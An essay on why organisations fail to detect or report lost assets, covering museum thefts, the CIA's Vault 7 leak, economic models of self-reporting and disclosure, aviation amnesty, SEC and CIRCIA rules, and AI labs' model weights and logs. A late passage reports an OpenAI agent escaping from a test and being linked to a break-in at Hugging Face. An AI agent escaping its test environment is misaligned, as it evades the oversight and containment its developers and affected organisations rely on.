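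Without a list, a thief may be caught only by luck. CNEWS's *British Museum* (2026) recounts an earlier inside theft at the museum, drawing on a recent book. Nigel Peverett worked in the department of prints and drawings for more than 20 years and stole over 300 works. The thefts came to light in April 1992, when someone saw him leaving with full pockets. He had 35 prints on him, and police found another 169 at his home.

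A complete inventory lets an organisation give a credible assurance that nothing is missing. Maria Balshaw, the director of Tate, told the MPs that her galleries had records of all their nearly 80,000 objects and audited them routinely, and that nothing had gone missing. She was also somewhat reassured that the Imperial War Museum could report 559 lost or misplaced objects out of 33 million, because this suggested that it kept track of its collection. A museum with poor records might have reported none because it had not noticed the losses.

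The government responded to the thefts by writing to other national museums for assurances about their procedures. Julie Elliott, another MP, asked the arts minister whether the British Museum would also have sent a reassuring letter before the thefts became public. The museum had given his department a similar assurance in 2021, when it said the allegations were baseless.

### The theft the CIA read about

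On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called "Vault 7". The CIA concluded that one of its employees had stolen them in the spring of 2016. Nobody at the agency noticed for about a year, and the originals were still on its network.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) explains why. The programmers who built the tools worked on a network called DevLAN, which had no system for recording what each user did and no robust record of activity on its servers. Users shared administrators' passwords, the agency had no effective controls on portable drives, and old data remained available indefinitely. The agency had also not divided most of the sensitive tools into compartments that only certain staff could open.

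Even if the agency had kept a good log, shared passwords would have made it hard to tell who had done what. If 20 people use the same administrator account and the log shows that the account copied an archive at midnight, any of the 20 could have done it. Each of them also has reason to think that nobody could prove who did.

The task force could not establish how much the employee took, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. To narrow this down, investigators had to work backwards from what WikiLeaks published. They had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, because the folder was better protected and too large to export easily, and because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer ones would have been easier to use. This reasoning is sensible, but WikiLeaks could have been holding material back, and it claimed to have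 released only a small part of what it had.

The task force wrote that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign government that kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that this was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems, the computer systems that its operational units ran for themselves. The same worry applies to AI labs' model weights.

This is strong evidence because the CIA was admitting its own failure in a document it didn't intend to publish. A redacted excerpt became public only after it appeared as evidence in a court case. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it from the Department of Justice, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

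Officials had certified and accredited DevLAN, and it met every requirement the CIA had at the time. But those requirements did not include monitoring users, so an inspector could confirm that the network followed the rules without learning whether anyone would notice a theft. The CIA did monitor users on its main office network. The units that owned mission systems had stayed outside that network's rules for the sake of speed, and could decide how, or whether, to police themselves. No single officer had the power to make every system secure, and the task force concluded that nobody was accountable as a result.

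Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity requirements that apply to the rest of the government, expecting them to do better. Wyden called the exemption a mistake. Outside rules might have helped, but only if someone from outside had also tested whether DevLAN could detect a theft. One simple test is for an authorised person to copy a large, harmless file to a portable drive and see whether anyone asks about it, and on DevLAN in 2016 probably nobody would have asked.

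### What better checks cost

Stricter checks produce false alarms as well as discoveries. If the president is genuinely unavailable on one visit in five, a rule that counts an unseen card as missing will raise two or three false alarms a year. The inspector can resolve each one by waiting to see the card, so the rule still takes little effort. Registering a museum's whole collection takes far more, and people resist being monitored. The CIA's task force blamed "cultural resistance", as well as decisions about resources, for the slow spread of monitoring to mission systems.

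Hiring an outside inspector for secret assets means paying a salary and adding another person who could leak them. The British Museum accepted a similar trade-off when it stopped letting anyone enter a strongroom alone, since every visit now takes up a second person's time.

| Failure | Where it happened | Test that would probably have caught the loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word taken for sight | The president's card, on Shelton's account | Wait until the card is in view, and treat it as missing until then | A few hours of an inspector's time and some awkward interruptions |
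| Incomplete list | The British Museum's unregistered gems | Register every object, then pick a few at random and find them | About £10 million over five years on the museum's estimate, and possibly more |
| Absent record | The CIA's DevLAN | Record copying under each user's own name, and make a trial copy to see whether anyone notices | Software, staff to read the alerts, and less privacy and speed for programmers |
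| Self-inspection | The museum's 2022 audit and the CIA's mission systems | Use an inspector from outside the unit, who reports to someone outside it | Another salary, and another person with access to the asset |

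## How penalties, deadlines and amnesties change the choice to report

Employers and governments can't inspect everything, so they also try to make people want to report. They can punish silence more heavily, treat people who report more leniently, or set a deadline. In the holder's inequality, inspections raise q, the chance of discovery. Penalties and leniency change r, the harm to the holder from reporting, and c, the harm from being found out, and some of these changes lead to fewer reports.

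### What a self-reporter should pay

If a regulator fines companies $1 million for losing customer data and discovers one unreported loss in ten, a company that stays silent pays $100,000 on average. Hardly any companies will report themselves if they are still fined the full $1 million.

The economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard model of law enforcement. In such a model, people report only if they pay no more than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of being caught:

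0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The regulator could therefore charge self-reporters $95,000. This barely weakens the deterrent, despite the large discount, because a company deciding how much to spend on protecting its data now faces a certain fine of $95,000 per loss instead of an average of $100,000. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authorities also save the cost of detecting companies that report, and that these companies no longer bear the risk of a much larger fine. If the missing item is a pathogen, reporting also lets someone start looking for it.

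No single charge for reporting suits all companies, because they disagree about q. A company that puts q at 5% expects silence to cost $50,000, so it won't pay $95,000 to report. If the regulator cut the charge to $45,000 to persuade that company to report, a company that puts q at 30% would pay $45,000 for a loss that used to cost it $300,000 on average, and would have less reason to be careful.

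A fine is also only part of the cost of reporting. Suppose customers would withdraw $300,000 of business whenever they heard of the loss. Silence would then cost 0.1 × $1.3 million = $130,000 on average, while reporting would cost $300,000 even if the regulator charged nothing. For reporting to cost no more than silence without better detection, the regulator would have to raise the fine for silence to $2.7 million.

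A government could instead pay companies to report, but *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) warns that a company might then encourage misconduct, profit from it, and collect a reward for reporting it.

### Why harsher penalties can reduce reporting

After a scandal, an organisation's first response is often to increase the penalty for losing a sensitive asset. This can discourage reporting if people who report a loss themselves face the same penalty.

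Suppose an employer penalises an engineer 8 points for losing a drive, whether she reports the loss or the employer discovers it, and adds 40 points if she hid it. She thinks an unreported loss has a 20% chance of being discovered. Her expected penalty for staying silent is 0.2 × (8 + 40) = 9.6 points, so she reports the loss and takes the 8. The employer then doubles the penalty for the loss to 16 points. Her expected penalty for staying silent rises to 0.2 × (16 + 40) = 11.2 points, which is now less than the 16 for reporting, so she stays silent. The increase discourages reporting because she is certain to bear it if she reports, but has only a 20% chance of bearing it if she doesn't.

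In general she reports only while

penalty for the loss ≤ q ÷ (1 − q) × extra penalty for hiding it

If a hidden loss has a 20% chance of being discovered, employees have reason to conceal it unless the penalty for the loss is at most a quarter of the extra penalty for hiding it. An employer who punishes losses with 16 units must therefore add at least 64 for concealment, which may be impossible if dismissal is its harshest penalty.

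Harsher penalties do make people more careful, so they may still be worthwhile. Suppose the new policy cuts losses from 100 drives a year to 80. Staff used to report all 100, but now they report none, and the employer discovers only 20% of the 80, or 16. The other 64 losses stay hidden, and a security chief who sees known losses fall from 100 to 16 will probably think the policy has worked much better than it has.

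### Why a company may choose to look less

Companies also choose how hard to look for wrongdoing, and penalties can discourage them from looking. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Under strict liability, a company pays for any employee wrongdoing that comes to light, however hard it tried to prevent it. Monitoring employees deters some violations but also uncovers others that the authorities might never have found. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by not monitoring.

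Suppose a company's employees secretly break the law ten times a year, each time doing $1 million of harm to other people. The authorities find out about 20% of the violations and fine the company $5 million for each of those. If the company spends $1 million on monitoring, violations fall to six a year, but the authorities find out about 60% of them.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring, full fine | Monitoring, reduced fine |
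|---|---|---|---|
| Violations a year | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Share that the authorities learn of | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Fine per violation found | $5m | $5m | $1.67m |
| Expected fines | $10m | $18m | $6m |
| Cost of monitoring | none | $1m | $1m |
| **Total cost to the company** | **$10m** | **$19m** | **$7m** |
| Harm to others | $10m | $6m | $6m |

Monitoring would prevent $4 million of harm for $1 million, but under the full fine it would cost the company an extra $9 million.

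The last column shows the kind of remedy Arlen and Kraakman propose. A company that monitors, investigates and reports pays a lower fine, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection ($1 million ÷ 0.6). A company that neglects these duties pays the high fine. The company in the example then does better to monitor.

Arlen and Kraakman would still fine the dutiful company. If it paid nothing, it would lose much of its reason to prevent violations, and the price of its products would not reflect the harm caused by making them. But they think a lower fine for companies that report makes a company's threat to report its employees believable. Without the discount, employees may doubt the threat, because by the time the company has to carry it out, a report would only hurt the company.

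The US federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had already reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states protected companies' internal environmental audits in some way. Arlen and Kraakman judged that neither approach gave companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A court also has to decide whether the monitoring was genuine, because a company can buy excellent software and never read its alerts.

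Reducing the penalty for a company that reports may do little for the engineer involved. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that leniency schemes for companies often shield the employees involved too, but that schemes for employees who report are rare. A reduced penalty also won't encourage a company to report if concealment is unlikely to be detected. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that formal penalties can deter, and the law can shape what people regard as wrong, only if detection is reliable.

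### Why outsiders don't treat silence as guilt

In principle, outsiders could force companies to disclose by assuming the worst about any that stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this could work. Suppose investors know that every company in an industry has had a breach, with damage spread evenly between 0 and 10. If no company discloses its damage, investors assume the average, 5. Companies with less damage than that gain by disclosing it. The remaining companies average 7.5, so those below 7.5 disclose too. This continues until only the worst-hit company is silent, and investors can infer that it had the most damage.

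This process, called unravelling, depends on investors knowing that each company has something to disclose. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined what happens when investors are unsure. A silent company may then be hiding a breach or may not have had one, and a company without a breach can't easily prove it.

Suppose that only one company in five has had a breach, and that companies hide those with damage above 1. Then 18% of all companies are hiding a breach, 2% have disclosed one and 80% never had one. The hidden breaches average 5.5, so silence lowers a company's share price by

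0.18 ÷ 0.98 × 5.5 ≈ 1.0

Disclosing a breach lowers the price by the amount of the damage, so any company with damage above 1 does better to keep quiet. The same calculation for other proportions gives:

| Share of companies that had a breach | Companies hide damage above | Share of breaches that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 90% | 6.3 | 37% |
| 99% | 8.7 | 13% |
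| 100% | nothing | none |

In the model, even if 99% of companies have had a breach, the worst 13% of breaches stay hidden. These percentages are only illustrative, because the model ignores legal penalties and assumes that damage is spread evenly, which it isn't in practice. But the model explains how most companies can stay silent without raising much suspicion, and why they disclose the milder breaches first. The estimate from share prices that managers disclose once investors are about 40% suspicious comes from a similar model.

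It also suggests that an outsider can sometimes make silence damaging to a company by showing that the company must have news. For example, when a software supplier announces that hackers have corrupted one of its updates, every customer who installed the update has something to report, even if only that it checked and found nothing.

### What audits can't distinguish

A regulator that receives no report has the same problem as the investors, but it can send an auditor. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015, later published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*) models a law that requires companies to report security breaches to an authority.

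In the model, each company decides how much to spend on security. A company has a 20% chance of missing a breach, and if it notices one, it chooses whether to report it. Reporting brings a disclosure cost, such as paperwork and lost reputation, but lets the authority warn other companies to which the breach could spread. The authority audits some companies at random, and an audit always finds any breach. A company that hasn't reported its breach still pays the disclosure cost, plus a sanction.

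A company reports if the chance of an audit is at least

disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + sanction)

This is the holder's inequality again, with the audit rate as q. Without audits, q is zero and no sanction is large enough to make a company report. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the authority must audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme apply this to the roughly 80,000 German companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, which would mean 40,000 audits.

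The authority can do fewer audits if it raises the sanction, but an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. In the model, the company pays the same sanction either way. The last column below shows what a company pays, as a multiple of the disclosure cost, if it didn't notice its breach and happens to be audited.

| Sanction, as a multiple of the disclosure cost | Companies to audit | Audits in Germany | Bill for an honest company |
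|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40,000 | 2 |
| 9 | 10% | 8,000 | 10 |
| 99 | 1% | 800 | 100 |

In every row, companies that did not notice their breach pay an average equal to the disclosure cost. As the sanction rises, fewer companies pay it, and each pays more. Most people would find the sanction in the last row unfair, and a court might refuse to impose it.

Laube and Böhme conclude that such a law does more good than harm only if breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure costs companies little, companies detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful warnings. They say there is no empirical evidence for the last condition. Using a related model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds that companies may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

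The model probably overstates the number of audits needed, since hackers, journalists and former employees also expose breaches. If they already expose 30%, the authority could raise the chance of discovery to 50% by auditing about 29% of companies, which is still an enormous number (some 23,000 in Germany). Requiring companies to record who learned what and when would be cheaper, and such records help an auditor distinguish concealment from ignorance. The running log of Uber's security team did this in the case against Joseph Sullivan.

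### How pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known amnesty for people who report themselves is in American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking its rules. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA set up a reporting programme after a 1974 airline crash revealed that different parts of the aviation system were not sharing information.

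The FAA decided that people would report more freely to another organisation, so pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the process. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, posts it back as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It also removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and passes urgent safety information to the FAA.

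The receipt is useful if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a radar recording. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
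- The pilot can prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes, which it sends to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which it sends to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for other reports, and its regulations forbid it to use them in enforcement against the pilot.

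This arrangement changes the reporter's calculation more than an ordinary discount would. Normally, confessing brings a certain loss, r. When a pilot reports a mistake to NASA, the FAA doesn't learn from the report who made it, so r is little more than the time it takes to fill in a form. Suppose a suspension would be a loss of 40 units to the pilot and the chance of discovery is only 5%. The average loss from staying silent is then 2 units, so even a purely self-interested pilot should file if the time spent on the form is worth less than that.

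The ten-day deadline also helps with the trap employees fall into when they put off a confession over a weekend. A pilot can wait overnight without losing anything, but has a clear reason to report before the ten days are up. Because the deadline can run from when the pilot "should have been aware", a pilot can't gain time by not looking into what happened.

### Does the aviation system work?

There is good evidence that the system attracts reports. The flight-training site Boldmethod says the system has received more than 1.5 million since it began operating in April 1976, or roughly 30,000 a year. AOPA says pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, which suggests that they are motivated by the incentive as well as by public spirit. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has managed it.

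It is much harder to show that the reports have prevented accidents. Flying became safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and there is no comparable country without such a system to serve as a control. Nor can we work out the number of mistakes from the number of reports, because nobody knows how many pilots don't file. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the lawyer Eisenbraun asked whether immunity was really the vital provision. The volume of reports can't settle this, because the system offers the waiver and confidentiality together.

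Hiding the reporter's name, as this design does, would also fail for a lost asset. The FAA can fix a confusing runway sign without knowing which pilot misread it. A security officer who learns from an anonymous note that a drive is missing needs to know whose drive it was, what was on it and where its holder last saw it. An amnesty for lost assets can waive the penalty, but it usually can't hide the reporter's name from the people doing the search. It would therefore not remove the shame or the fear of what colleagues and managers might do informally.

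### The objection that amnesty excuses negligence

An amnesty lets careless people escape punishment. If a pilot strays into the wrong airspace because they did not read the chart, and then avoids a penalty by reporting the mistake, this seems unfair to pilots who did read the chart. Other pilots may also take less care if they know they can avoid a penalty the same way.

The waiver's conditions answer part of this objection. It does not cover deliberate violations or incompetence, and a pilot can't use it again for five years after the FAA finds them in violation. The violation also still goes on record. But the waiver covers "inadvertent" violations, which include plenty of ordinary carelessness, so the objection is partly right.

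An amnesty for careless mistakes gives up few punishments if most of those mistakes would otherwise go undiscovered. If the FAA would discover only 5% of pilots' mistakes without an amnesty, 95% of careless pilots would escape punishment anyway, and nobody would learn from what they did. By offering the amnesty, the FAA gives up the remaining 5% of punishments in return for many reports. For the same reason, an amnesty is a worse choice where discovery is likely. If a laboratory counts its vials every morning and finds 90% of losses within a day, it would give up many deserved punishments under a general waiver and learn of few losses that it would not have found anyway.

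Kaplow and Shavell's rule is a compromise because it lowers the penalty for people who report rather than removing it. An employer could, for instance, give a formal warning to someone who reports a lost drive the same day and dismiss someone who hides it.

The exclusion of accidents is harder to defend. Two pilots can make the same mistake, and one of them loses the waiver only because another aircraft was in the way. That pilot also has the stronger reason to keep quiet. But few people would accept an amnesty for a crash that killed passengers, and investigators will hear about a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. A lost pathogen or copied file can do just as much harm without anyone noticing, so the case for including serious incidents in an amnesty is stronger for those losses.

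### When the clock starts

Governments have mostly relied on deadlines to get companies to report. The event that starts the countdown often matters more than the number of hours allowed.

| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on classified information | Immediately | Knowing that information is lost or may be |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data |
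| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | 24 hours for an early warning | Becoming aware of a significant incident |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA), not yet in force | 72 hours | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred |
| US securities rule for listed companies | Four business days | Deciding that the incident is material |

A rule the SEC adopted in July 2023 requires a listed company to publicly describe a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To judge this, the company has to weigh the likely damage to its reputation and customer relationships as well as its direct losses.

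Materiality measures importance to investors, which can differ greatly from danger to the public. If a theft costs a $500 billion company $50 million, the loss is 0.01% of the company's value. Its lawyers could reasonably call that immaterial, even if the stolen file helps someone build a weapon.

Critics of fast disclosure argue that it reveals a company's weaknesses before the company can repair them, and so attracts further attacks. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* points out that this risk gives companies a reason to manipulate information about incidents to delay disclosure. The SEC's rule partly addresses this criticism by letting companies leave out technical details whose disclosure would hamper their response.

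### What the SEC punished and what it dropped

The SEC's main cases against companies for playing down attacks arose from a single hack, which became public in 2020. Hackers linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and used it to get into many of the organisations that installed the update.

In October 2024 four technology companies that the hackers had reached settled charges of misleading investors, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings:

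| Company | Penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described the risk of attacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Mentioned access to a limited number of emails, but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described intrusions and the risks from them only in generic terms |
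| Mimecast | $990,000 | Did not disclose what kind of code the hackers took, or how many encrypted passwords and other credentials |

All four had made these statements before the four-day rule existed, so the SEC was punishing them for what they told investors, not for reporting late. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the omitted details were not material and the SEC was judging crime victims with hindsight.

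The penalties were small compared with what disclosure can cost, as Yahoo found during its sale to Verizon. Suppose a company expects disclosure to cost $20 million and the penalty for hiding the breach to be $4 million. By Laube and Böhme's formula, it gains from reporting only if the chance of discovery is at least 20 ÷ 24, or 83%.

The SEC had gone further against SolarWinds itself, suing the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud in October 2023. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. The judge let the SEC continue with claims about an earlier statement on the company's website about its security practices. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims and cannot bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

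The dismissal set no precedent against future cases, because the SEC did not lose at trial, but a security chief who read about it could reasonably lower their estimate of c. The disclosure rule remained in place. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, a lawyers' guide written as the critical-infrastructure rule neared completion, still tells listed companies to file within four days of their determination.

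### The American rule that is not yet in force

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health and information technology to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and to report ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties won't begin until CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA estimated that the version it proposed in April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

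Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for its reporting rule, and then its own target of May 2026, after receiving many comments. It held four days of public meetings in June 2026, with more than 1,200 participants. It also missed the September target, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. Nobody outside government yet knows whom the final version will cover. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

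CISA will be able to subpoena information, and the government can go to court to enforce the law, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) explains. The proposed rule would also make organisations keep records of reported incidents for two years. These powers are useful once CISA suspects something, but they are not random audits. Auditing half of 316,000 organisations would take 158,000 audits, which is not feasible. The chance of discovery will therefore depend largely on what CISA hears from others, such as a second victim of the same hackers. CISA's new reporting form, introduced in November for the existing, mostly voluntary system, may help because it records attackers' techniques in standard terms, which makes related incidents easier to match.

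### How "we are still investigating" stretches a deadline

A company that has just found an intruder usually knows very little, so "we are still investigating" is an honest answer and often the only one. But the company can keep giving that answer for weeks, and outsiders have almost no way to tell when it stops being true.

Suppose a listed company finds an intruder on 1 March. By 8 March its technical staff think it 60% likely that customer data was stolen, and on 29 March an outside specialist confirms the theft. The lawyers ask for a cost estimate, which is ready on 19 April, and executives decide on 26 April that the incident is material. The company then has four business days to tell investors, so it can report eight weeks after finding the intruder and say it met the deadline. If it instead had 72 hours from when it reasonably believed data had been stolen, its report would have been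 due by about 11 March if 60% counts as reasonable belief, or by 1 April if only confirmation does.

The SEC tried to limit this by requiring companies to decide on materiality "without unreasonable delay" after they discover an incident. But someone has to prove later that a delay was unreasonable, and each step in the example has a sensible explanation. A company that doesn't investigate an incident properly, like Yahoo in 2014, may also never decide that the incident is material, in which case the reporting clock never starts.

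Some delay is unavoidable. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a preprint that reviews 14 academic sources, attributes part of the problem to the difficulty of turning technical findings into the format required by law. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research in which companies disclosed 90% of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people within a year of the breach, while larger breaches took up to 18 months to reach a similar level. The researchers suggest that attackers who target large collections of data may hide their tracks better. Companies may also hesitate longer to report larger breaches. It isn't possible to separate the two explanations using these figures, because the delay is measured from the breach rather than from its discovery.

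A useful test is whether the investigation could still find something that would make a report unnecessary. On 8 March it could still find that the data never left. After 29 March, no finding would make a report unnecessary for a regulator concerned with stolen data. The remaining work will show the size and cost of the theft, which the company can report later. The CDC's division director was in a similar position while waiting for a meeting about the misdirected H5N1.

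Rule-makers can apply the test in advance by starting the reporting deadline when an organisation suspects or reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and by accepting an incomplete first report. CIRCIA takes this approach, with supplementary reports as new information arrives. The first report can go to an agency in confidence, which avoids alarming investors over a theft that may not have happened.

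Companies could also keep a daily record of what they know and who knows it, so that an inspector can check the dates later. But lawyers tend to favour confidentiality. Mondaq's guide to the upcoming mandates, for example, advises companies to assess incidents as part of a privileged internal investigation, which can make it harder for an outsider to establish when the company learned the facts.

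Earlier deadlines bring in more false alarms. If companies report whenever they think a theft is at least 60% likely, and judge the odds correctly, up to 40% of those reports will concern thefts that never happened. CISA would need enough staff to sort through the reports. Many comments on its proposed rule asked it to reduce the burden of reporting and define its terms more clearly.

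## Model weights and logs as assets that can be lost unnoticed

A reporting deadline can't start until someone suspects an incident, and when a thief copies a file, the people who use the original have no reason to suspect anything. The files that matter most at an AI lab are its model weights and the logs of what people and AI agents did on its systems.

### What a thief gains from weights

A lab that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on computers it controls, so it can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the lab can do none of these things. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They get the results of the lab's research and computing without paying for either, and the lab can't cancel the stolen copy as it could a stolen password.

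Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear. A thief therefore gains most by using the weights early and quietly. For example, a foreign government might keep the theft secret and use the weights in cyber-attacks.

Weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. After the Vault 7 theft, the CIA could not determine how much had been taken. A lab with records as poor as the CIA's might discover a theft without being able to tell whether its best model was taken.

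Stealing access to a model is much easier to notice than stealing its weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes hackers who use companies' stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys) to run AI models at the victims' expense. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, so victims learn of the theft from the bill, if not sooner. Someone who runs stolen weights pays for their own computers, so the lab gets no bill that would reveal the theft.

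### What the logs contain

A lab's logs can contain prompts from customers and staff, experimental results, AI models' written reasoning, and the commands that agents ran. They may also contain credentials, because people paste these into prompts and agents use them. A rival could learn from the logs what the lab's researchers are trying and what has failed, and a criminal could use the credentials to get into other systems.

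Thefts of this kind of material can also affect the victim's business customers. In October 2026 criminals twice broke into systems used by Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses. Greig reports that they took credentials, datasets and billing records. Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. One of its customers, the software company Notion, heard of the incident on 2 November, but Fireworks did not tell Notion until 6 November that the intruders might have reached customer data.

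Investigators need logs too. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), the complaint cites questions he allegedly asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. It also cites chatbot prompts about building a "continuous audio recorder", from an account linked to a family member. He is presumed innocent unless convicted. Such logs help investigators, but a spy who stole them would also learn something about where OpenAI's leaders meet.

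Because logs are sensitive, a lab has good reasons to let few people read them. Those few then control what everyone else can find out, because they can delete the logs or never search them. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face suffered a break-in and reported it to the FBI. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* notes that OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only after its staff found evidence in system logs, roughly ten days after an agent escaped from a test.

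### How the evidence expires

Suppose a researcher copies weights to an unapproved server to finish an experiment, and later learns that outsiders could have reached the server. Nothing is missing, and she can delete the copy in a minute. The only trace is a log entry, which the lab keeps for three months. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone reads the entry, the chance of discovery on the first day is

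1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

In the earlier example of the holder's inequality, reporting brought 10 units of trouble and being caught staying silent brought 40, so silence looked better whenever the chance of discovery was below 25%. On the first day, the researcher therefore has a slight reason to report. A month later, the chance of discovery has dropped to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and silence looks better. After three months, the chance is zero.

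The engineer with the missing drive stayed silent because delay made the consequences of confessing worse. The researcher would stay silent even if delay had no such effect, because each day brings the log entry closer to deletion.

The length of time that a lab keeps its logs also determines whether investigators can reconstruct a theft that they hear about late. If each theft has a 10% chance of coming to light in any given month, by whatever route, the results are:

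| Logs kept for | Share of thefts that come to light while the log still exists |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% |
| 3 months | 27% |
| 12 months | 72% |
| 24 months | 92% |

Keeping logs for longer gives a thief more to steal and exposes more of what customers typed. A lab can limit both risks by deleting the text of prompts fairly soon, and still keep the much smaller record of who opened which file for years.

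Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI reorganised a service and left out a setting, so it stopped recording certain events in the audit logs that business customers use to see who changed what in their accounts. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. OpenAI says it discovered the gap in February 2026 because customers reported it. Engineers fixed the fault within about two and a quarter hours of opening an incident.

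OpenAI could rebuild many of the entries from other data, but not the names and internet addresses of the people who had made the changes. A customer might know that someone had created a new access key in December but be unable to find out who. These logs covered customers' accounts rather than access to weights, and nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that the loss was deliberate. Still, the gap came to light only after about three months, when an outsider complained. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in logging.

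### From the researcher to the government

How news of a copied model would travel through a lab is partly documented, mostly at OpenAI, and the rest has to be inferred from other fields.

Many researchers at OpenAI could reach sensitive material, according to a Reuters investigation published in November 2026 and carried by The Indian Express. Reuters interviewed five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Three of the people also said that researchers often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing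 new models, without always having the changes checked for security problems.

Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that a shared code repository makes it easier to work across projects but does not isolate them as separate repositories would. AI coding agents add to the risk because they can have broad and lasting access. The size and disorder of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred intruders, but an agent can now search it quickly.

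OpenAI disputes that it has neglected security. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the shared store contains no model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. This suggests that management now takes the problem seriously and that much needed fixing.

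According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a developer at Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, resigned publicly in September 2026 and similarly criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack.

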